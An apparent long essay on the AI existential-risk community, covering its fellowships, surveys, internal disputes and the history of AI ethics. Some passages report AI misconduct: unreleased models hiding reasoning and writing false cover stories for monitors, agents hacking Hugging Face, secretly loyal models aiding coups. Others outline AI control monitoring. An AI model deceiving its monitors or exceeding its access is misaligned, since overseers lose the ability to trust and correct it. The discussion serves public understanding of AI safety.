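Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. GovAI, an AI policy think tank, had 1,300 applications for its winter 2026 fellowship, according to *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*. Applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years. Some programmes still leave places empty because they can't find enough people who meet their standards.

The fellowships together expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice McAleese's estimate of the field's entire workforce the year before. If even half of them found jobs in the field, it would roughly double in a year. Some people do more than one fellowship, and some courses are short, but there still probably aren't enough jobs for all the graduates.

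The main shortage is of experienced people to supervise juniors. John Teichman of MATS did 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him they couldn't spare the time to train juniors, so they wanted people who could work almost unsupervised. They put the most weight on having worked with a candidate themselves or a recommendation from someone they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

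This makes sense for a small organisation, where one bad hire can do a lot of damage. But a capable scientist from outside the network may do worse than a less capable one whom everybody knows. AI companies are a partial exception. Teichman found that they mostly use their own engineers for jobs building safety measures into products, so some of the people who do this work may never have taken part in a fellowship or a forum.

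### Publishing on forums

Many members publish their work first, and sometimes only, on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Machine-learning researchers also usually put papers online before anyone has reviewed them, but academics normally submit them to a conference as well, where anonymous reviewers can reject them. A lot of safety research never goes through this kind of review.

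The main reason for skipping peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Someone who expects AGI in two years will be especially reluctant to wait. Peer review in computer science is also not a very high standard. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that a leading conference published a warning against it.

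Forum readers can be better at finding errors, and much faster. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported what a panel of experts thought about AI progress. The institute had asked them to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute presented this as the probability of rapid progress, although the experts had predicted a share of the panel, not a probability. Forum users objected, and the institute corrected its report within weeks. McAleese's readers likewise found several problems with his headcount soon after he posted it, though the duplicate entry for Apart Research remained.

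The drawback is that the readers tend to share the author's assumptions. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities avoided the usual academic venues. Some said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper or were too busy, and others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network, keep reinventing existing methods. A job in alignment is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, because existing members have to trust you first.

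In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on whether AI systems scheme against their makers to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted the animals to talk, and they read too much into the animals' behavior. Summerfield and his colleagues took scheming seriously as a risk, but worried that a small, close-knit group with overlapping membership had written most of the papers on it.

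Many insiders share the concern. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, lists insularity among the movement's mistakes that they mentioned most often. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, published a long article on the problem.

### Who they are

There is no good demographic survey of the x-risk community. The usual substitute is the 2024 EA Survey, which 2,078 people answered. About 69% were men and 26% women, 75% were white, and the median age was 31. Almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 200. 70% placed themselves on the left or centre left, 12% in the centre and fewer than 5% on the right, while 7% called themselves libertarians.

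These numbers may not apply to people who worry about AI. A quarter of the respondents were vegan, which probably reflects the movement's interest in farmed animals more than its interest in AI. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that the survey also asked people to divide resources between several broad causes, so someone who gives only to malaria charities counts as much as an alignment researcher. The survey also misses people like Geoffrey Hinton, who never joined EA. How well it represents EA itself is uncertain, because nobody knows the movement's true composition and less committed members are probably less likely to fill in a long questionnaire.

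The number of respondents had fallen by about 40% since 2022, and a smaller share were firmly on the left. One reader suspected that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals. The researchers checked this by following people they could identify in both surveys. Leftists were no more likely than people in the centre to have stopped responding, but about 27% of those on the left in 2022 now called themselves centre left.

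### The Summit survey

The best recent evidence about what leading members believe comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine put it at 70% or more.

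The 25% figure covers more than AI killing everyone. The question didn't mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that it might not be a bad outcome. Another would not count machines running the world according to human values as disempowerment.

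The difference can be large. In the discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction over the following 300 years. Multiplying the two gives

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%,

so a person who expects an AI takeover with a probability of about one in three may put extinction at less than one in ten. (Greenblatt also expects about half of the people alive to die if AI takes over, so this is not much comfort.)

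The median attendee gave even odds of AGI by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The definition covers manual jobs such as barbering and building, and several respondents said they would have given an earlier date for office work alone. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25, so timing explains about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

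The answers about spending were more surprising. The organisers asked whether the community should put more or less into various problems than it does now:

- For people using AI to seize power, such as a permanent dictatorship, 73% wanted more.
- For making the long-run future better, rather than just avoiding disaster, the average answer was also "more", though less strongly.
- For takeover by misaligned AI, the classic fear of the community, opinion leaned slightly towards less. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more.

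Attendees favoured advocacy and policy when asked which kinds of work most needed a large increase. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 options. They may still have thought it important, since someone can believe that technical research deserves the largest budget but want the next dollar to go to lobbying. It is also unclear whether respondents were supposed to assume that more money for one kind of work meant less for another.

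A critic of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with each other, had given them memos arguing that human power grabs deserved more attention, and had then reported their agreement as a finding. He guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. The organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had largely decided which memos became prominent. That reply is reasonable about the memos but does little to answer the complaint about the guest list. Another commenter named several schools of thought in the field, and an attendee estimated that only about half were decently represented.

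### How other groups compare

People who choose a career in preventing extinction will tend to think extinction is likely, so the obvious check is to ask people who work on AI but haven't made that choice. The standard source is a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has run four times. Her results appear below, alongside those from the Summit and two other groups.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Result |
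|---|---|---|---|
| 59 Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | About two years later | Nearly the same question as the researchers | Mean 50.5% |
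| American public | 2026 | How serious the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% said at least moderate |

The researchers' mean is three times their median because a minority gave very high numbers. Their question had no deadline, which should have raised their estimates relative to the Summit's, while the Summit's estimates included causes other than AI. So the gap between the two groups is probably real, but nobody can say exactly how much of it comes from the different wording of the questions.

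The wording of the question affects the answers. Grace and her colleagues asked another group of researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the original question, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that disaster. People evidently find a catastrophe more plausible when someone describes how it would happen.

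Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is more critical and connects the survey with effective altruism's growing interest in AI. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, the survey reached thousands of people who had published at leading conferences, which makes it a much better guide to the profession than a meeting about existential risk. Of those who responded, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

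The 2023 survey's age is a more serious problem. In October 2025, AI Impacts was still promising the results of a 2024 survey in its *FAQ*. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. The 241 language models it tested had learned from human writing, so their answers are not much of an independent check. Most researchers had not seen an AI agent do a day's work when they answered in 2023, and they might well answer differently now.

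The Harvard audience shows how much survey results depend on who attends. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), audience members gave their high estimates before the speakers began. They were more pessimistic than the Summit's attendees, who work on the subject professionally. Most had presumably come because they were already worried. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, which may have changed the answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers another group close to the community. Half of those forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

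Professional forecasters with no stake in AI have been far less worried. In a 2022 tournament, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Both groups were estimating extinction alone, so their numbers should be lower than the Summit's. The two groups' estimates barely converged, even after weeks of argument. Across all participants, excluding a few who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

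Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, asked national security professionals how the danger compared with the benefits of American leadership in AI. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that for 61%, the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue that leadership. This shows concern but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was, since one person's threshold may be 1% and another's 30%. The think tank's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) discloses that the Future of Life Institute supported the project.

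The *Politico* poll of the American public has the same limitation. A respondent who calls the risk "moderate" might mean 2% or 40%, and may never have thought about it before the poll.

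## What do its members disagree about?

Members disagree about whether to build advanced AI at all, whether to work for the companies that build it, and whether rogue AI or power-hungry people are the greater danger. Of two members who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, one might train models at Anthropic while the other protests outside its offices. In the autumn of 2026, members also began to argue in public about whether humanity should ever let AI take charge.

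### Six clusters

The forum writer aog divides members into those who want to stop AI and those who want to make it safer, which is a good start. Members who argued over the Summit survey made a finer division, into about six clusters.

The people around MIRI, led by Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, think that anyone who builds a superintelligence with today's methods will lose control of it and everyone will die. They doubt that alignment research can succeed in time, so they campaign for an international treaty to halt development.

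PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants much the same thing but argues from a weaker premise. Its members believe companies should not impose even a few per cent chance of killing everyone on people who never agreed to it. They lobby politicians and demonstrate outside AI companies. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, harshly criticises safety researchers who take jobs at these companies. Members of a smaller group, Stop AI, block office doors and accept arrest.

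The EA-linked research centres include Redwood, METR and Forethought, an Oxford group that MacAskill helped to found. They expect companies to keep developing AI, and look for precautions that even a company in a hurry would adopt. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt helped to develop Redwood's approach, *AI control*, which assumes that a strong model may already be working against its makers. A weaker, trusted model rates how suspicious each of the strong model's actions is, and people check the highest-rated ones. People in this cluster vary widely in how worried they are. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many EA members, including some who work in AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes "open wounds and persistent online attacks" between Yudkowsky's camp and the one around Open Philanthropy.

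Russell, Bengio and Hinton are the best-known members of a group that came out of academic machine learning. They see the danger as a scientific problem that needs regulation, public money and perhaps a different kind of AI. In 2025 Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, to build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Such a system would be close to the "tools" that Karnofsky recommended in 2012.

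Another cluster worries more about AI's effect on society as a whole than about any single AI system. Jan Kulveit, David Krueger, David Duvenaud and others argued in a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people could lose control even if no AI rebelled. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, produces the revenue and fights the wars, that reason disappears. This cluster's remedies are the least developed. They include measuring how much influence people still have and strengthening the institutions that protect it.

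Anthropic's staff form the sixth cluster, with Dario Amodei as its main voice. They think other companies will build AGI whatever Anthropic does, and that experiments on the strongest models are the best way to learn how to align them. Many came from the EA-linked centres but are more willing to race than their former colleagues.

### Build it safely, or stop?

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller of September 2025. They argue that engineers grow a modern AI more than they design it, and that nobody can tell what its goals are by looking at the billions of numbers inside it. Those goals may match what the engineers rewarded during training but diverge afterwards. In the same way, evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had children, yet people invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. A superintelligence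 whose goals had drifted like this could wipe people out without hating them, because it would have other uses for the Earth.

The last step of the argument is that engineers, who usually learn from their failures, can only practise on AI that is too weak to take over. Their methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to put AI chips under international monitoring, and suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without being monitored. They would also ban research into more efficient training, because it lets people do more with fewer chips.

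Gradualists reasonably reply that evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can test a model at every stage and change its training when they dislike the result. Models have also learned a lot about human values from human writing. Gradualists expect the lessons of today's experiments to apply to later systems too. MIRI answers that a model will pass any test it recognises as a test.

Recent evidence supports MIRI on this point. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios about unreleased models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and a model that deceives a monitor to get a better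 score would not necessarily try to take over the world. Still, their accounts suggest that a safety method can work on one generation of models and fail on the next.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be safe and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed it, and more than 100,000 others followed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not. The ban would treat superintelligence like a nuclear reactor, for which engineers have to make a safety case before they switch it on. One could object that scientists can hardly agree that a superintelligence is safe before anyone has built one, but if nobody can make that case, that is a reason to wait.

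Anthropic has argued since 2023 that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded companies at the frontier. According to Justen, supporters say such a company can do research that requires the strongest models, put pressure on its rivals to match its safety commitments, and warn governments if something goes wrong.

Whether this works depends on how much the extra competitor speeds up the race. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if a careless company builds superintelligence first, and 20% if a careful one does. If only careless companies compete, the risk is 40%. If a careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to

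0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%.

But if the added competition makes everyone hurry, raising both risks by ten percentage points, the total is back to 40%, though nobody knows the real numbers.

OpenAI and DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's scaling policy within months of it, which supports the claim that a careful company can set standards. But Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic should stay close to the state of the art without racing ahead, and its models are now among the strongest in the world. In early 2026 Anthropic revised its scaling policy and dropped what many in the community had understood as a promise to pause at certain levels of risk. It reasoned that stopping alone would hand the lead to less responsible companies, an argument that each of its rivals can also make.

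A treaty would remove that excuse, so much of the dispute is about whether one is possible. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the companies' chief executives are desperate because they are "a few years away from building something they are scared of", according to openparliament.ca. He said they would like the race defused but generally don't believe it can be. MIRI and PauseAI think governments have barely tried to defuse it.

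Altman and Brockman took a middle position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They accept part of MIRI's case but do not say where the limit should be. If a system can deceive its testers, they may not discover that it has passed a safe limit until afterwards.

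### Inside the companies or outside?

Members disagree about whether to work at AI companies. Supporters say that safety staff can experiment on models that outsiders may not see for months, and that if everyone who worries about extinction refuses to put safeguards into the products, less worried people will do it. Campaigners answer that safety staff make a company look responsible and help it recruit, and that safety research can make its products more useful, as the method behind ChatGPT did. They add that employees have salaries, shares and friends to lose if they speak out.

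The people who talked to Mills provide evidence for both sides. Without insiders, the public would not have learned that the companies have models they struggle to contain. But several employees said they thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that profit would come before safety. Working inside the companies had evidently not given them the influence they wanted. An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

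Some employees of AI companies want to keep future models inside the companies instead of releasing them. This would make the models harder for criminals to use, but campaigners and outside scientists would have to rely on insiders for most of what they know about them. It might not prevent accidents either, since the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on unreleased models.

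On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press reported both accounts. They are partly compatible, since a safety researcher could share something with METR for good reasons and still break a company rule. The three also wrote that they feared the affair had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If it had, the affair weakened the case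 for working inside OpenAI, regardless of who was right about the rules.

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested, and more than a hundred million people read his post within a day. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, objects that Coxon feared AGI long before he joined the industry, and argues that he timed his exit with help from an EA network. Goertzel has been trying to build AGI since before Yudkowsky argued with him about it in 2000, and is openly hostile to this network, but he accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's post is poor evidence that working at Anthropic frightens previously calm programmers, but Coxon may still have described the danger accurately. Coxon could resign only once, but his resignation reached far more people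 than an internal memo could have, which shows what outsiders can offer.

### Rogue machines or power-hungry people?

Most of the community's early writing concerned machines that escape human control, but an AI that obeys perfectly could be dangerous too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought explained why in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. A general who wants to seize power needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems could do their jobs without refusing. Someone with enough access at an AI company might also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and the government and the army might then adopt it without knowing.

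In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill urged effective altruists to look beyond traditional AI safety to neglected problems such as the concentration of power and AI's effects on persuasion. Most Summit attendees also wanted more work on human takeovers. MIRI's supporters can reply that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence follow orders, so a would-be dictator who tried to use one would die with everyone else.

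The answer therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Suppose, for simplicity, that a misaligned superintelligence always takes over, and that if the superintelligence is aligned, there is a 20% chance that someone uses it to seize power. If alignment has a 50% chance of working, the risk of an AI takeover is 50% and the risk of a human takeover is 0.5 × 20% = 10%. If alignment has a 90% chance of working, the risk of an AI takeover falls to 10%, but the risk of a human takeover rises to 0.9 × 20% = 18%. Progress on alignment makes a human takeover more likely, unless something else prevents it.

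The remedies can also conflict. Replacing the competing companies with one government project would end the race and make the models easier to guard, but it would give a few people enormous power. An AI that refuses illegal orders would make a coup harder, but it might also refuse correction, which its makers need it to accept.

### Should humanity ever hand over control?

The writer Connor Williams uses the word "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI and let it decide the species' future. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Williams accuses EA of being too close to AI companies and too open to this idea, and wants humanists to take the lead instead. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Williams calls handoverism mainstream in EA and cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra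 Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it.

That estimate deserves caution. When Teslo wrote *Handing over humanity* (2026), the move to San Francisco was only three weeks in the past. The essay opens with an employee of a big AI company who expects a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule humanity permanently, but who called this "not my preferred outcome", just better than everyone dying. In a Harvard lecture that October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the main force in society, "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Any figure for support should leave out people who are merely resigned to the outcome.

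Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of a handover compare it with self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive less once the cars have proved statistically safer than human drivers. They argue that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person can, it may be unethical to insist on human control.

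The comparison has limits. Everyone agrees that a car should not crash, so accident figures can show which driver is better. But people disagree about what a government should do, and no figures can settle that. A passenger can also get out of a car, whereas voters who handed power to a superintelligence might be unable to take it back.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want AI to make the decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He suggested that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in humans. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic added that it trains its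 models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender free will to AI, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

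Most of his earlier remarks fit this distinction, since they concern tasks. The essay on the economy is harder to reconcile with it, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he had presented that idea only as one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams does not believe the denial, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. It may also be hard to keep tasks separate from government. If AI drafts every law and budget, and no official understands them well enough to object, elections may change very little. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes much the same danger.

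A few prominent technologists go much further and object to favouring humans over digital life. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for doing so.

Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, is more worried about people with kinder motives. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that many influential employees of AI companies lean towards *total utilitarianism*, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, added up across all beings that can feel. The theory gives humans no special status, so if AIs turn out to be conscious, happier than people and far more numerous, it seems to favour giving them almost everything. According to Hendrycks, Bostrom's old institute sometimes distinguished x-risk,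 which concerned all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", which concerned only humans. If blissful AIs replaced humanity, that would be an hx-risk disaster but hardly an x-risk one. Bostrom's argument from 10^16 future lives doesn't rule out such a replacement either, because AIs might live those lives instead of humans.

Hendrycks also cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss a compromise that would give such AIs 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. If the economy grew to 10,000 times its present size, humanity's share would equal everything it has now. But people would have to trust the AIs to keep the agreement.

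Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he criticises would endorse extinction, but he fears what they would do if they had to choose. If the public voted to keep humans in charge, a utilitarian engineer who thought this would make the future far less happy might release an AI that could overrule the voters. Hendrycks calls this an insider threat, and suggests that the US government should block such people's influence once AI can do most AI research by itself.

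Hendrycks's evidence about what these employees believe is weaker than his account of the philosophy. He points to EA friendships and marriages at Anthropic, but these don't show what anyone would do in his scenario. He also relies on an estimate by Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks himself has a tie to a competitor of Anthropic, since he became safety adviser to Musk's xAI in 2023, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*.

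One commenter on the forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* wrote that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. Another noted that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has to solve alignment first, since a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals. A third objected to Hendrycks's alternative, "Eigenism", in which people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. They read the theory as giving a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. These are good answers to the claim that utilitarians must want to replace humanity, but the first would be much weaker if scientists found that AIs were conscious and happy.

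### Facts, strategy and values

Better evidence about alignment would change most of these disputes without ending them. If alignment proved easy, the main argument for stopping would fail, though PauseAI could still object that nobody had asked the public. The danger of coups would matter more. The argument about handing over control to AI would also matter more, because people could then build an AI fit to receive it. If alignment proved nearly impossible, almost nobody would want a handover, and Anthropic would find it much harder to justify building stronger models.

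The speed of progress mainly affects strategy. If superintelligence is a decade away, insiders can improve their methods with each new model and governments have time to negotiate. If it is months away, the case for stopping is stronger, but a treaty is harder to arrange in time. An insider may then do more good by resigning than by doing another year of research, or may be one of the few people who could have noticed a problem by staying.

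Members who agree about all of this could still disagree about values. PauseAI would refuse a 2% chance of extinction that some Anthropic employees might accept for the sake of curing diseases. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would keep humans in charge even if an AI would govern better.

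## Why did AI ethics researchers reject it?

Most AI ethics researchers either reject the x-risk community's shared belief that people could lose control of AI or think the danger is too remote to plan around. By 2023, when warnings of extinction reached the front pages, they had spent years documenting the harm that existing systems did to particular people. Many saw the warnings as a distraction that also made AI companies' products sound more impressive than they were.

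### Where AI ethics came from

AI ethics grew out of studies of automated discrimination. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a program that had learned word associations from a large body of text completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The same year, Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica investigated software that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people.

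The software's maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. The software labels 50 people in the first group as high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. The label is right 60% of the time in both groups. But it is wrong about 20 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 40%, and about 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10%. Researchers soon proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can give the label the same meaning in each group and also equalise the error rates, so people have to choose between them however much computing power they have.

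The field's best-known experiment came two years later. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. The error rates were:

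| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. A company that published only the last column could still call its product ready for sale.

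Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments might explain the gap. They repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and included both light and dark faces, and found the same pattern. They cautioned that skin colour might matter less than face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the companies' training data. The study tested software's guesses about gender, though it is often misdescribed as a test of facial recognition, which means working out who someone is. Police forces were, however, already using recognition software from the same industry.

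They presented the paper in February 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. The conference, now called FAccT, became the field's main meeting.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's exit from Google

Gebru moved to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led the ethical AI team. In 2020 they worked with the linguist Emily Bender and others on a paper about large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (published in 2021). They described such a model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They argued that language pairs form with meaning, but training text contains only the form, so a model trained on it has no access to the meaning. In their view, any sense a reader finds in the output comes from the reader,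 just as we all imagine the person behind a letter.

Most of the paper was about harm. Internet text overrepresents people who are young, rich or hostile to minorities, and a model trained on it learns their views. The datasets were too big for anyone to document, so nobody could say what was in them. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as a project could afford to document. They also warned that extremists could use fluent models to fill recruitment forums with posts from imaginary sympathisers.

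Their environmental evidence was weaker. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Google researchers later calculated that the search had emitted 88 times less.

In a last-minute video meeting in late November 2020, Google executive Megan Kacholia ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the two sides' emails.

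Gebru wrote to a mailing list for women at Google's AI laboratory and their allies. She said more than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment, and that she had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing. She then received an order to retract it, with no explanation. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she couldn't know who had written them. She told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results.

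Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived a day before its deadline, but reviewers needed two weeks. He said it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said Gebru had demanded the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and had said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. He called this a resignation. Gebru said she had asked to discuss a final date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her account before she got back.

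Both sides agree that she set conditions and offered to leave. But she offered to negotiate a leaving date, not to resign immediately, so it is fair to say that Google pushed her out. Dean's scientific complaint doesn't explain the severity of Google's response either, since missing references can be added. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft already had 128 references, and Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had only ever checked his papers for sensitive material.

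Within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition in protest. Google fired Mitchell the following February, and when the paper came out in March it listed her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her exit. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) names the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and George Soros's Open Society Foundations as its backers, and promises research free of "Big Tech's pervasive influence". DAIR started with $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). In the same year, Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth $665 million on paper.

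### The open break of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, and the researchers who wrote that paper were furious. One of them, Mitchell, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

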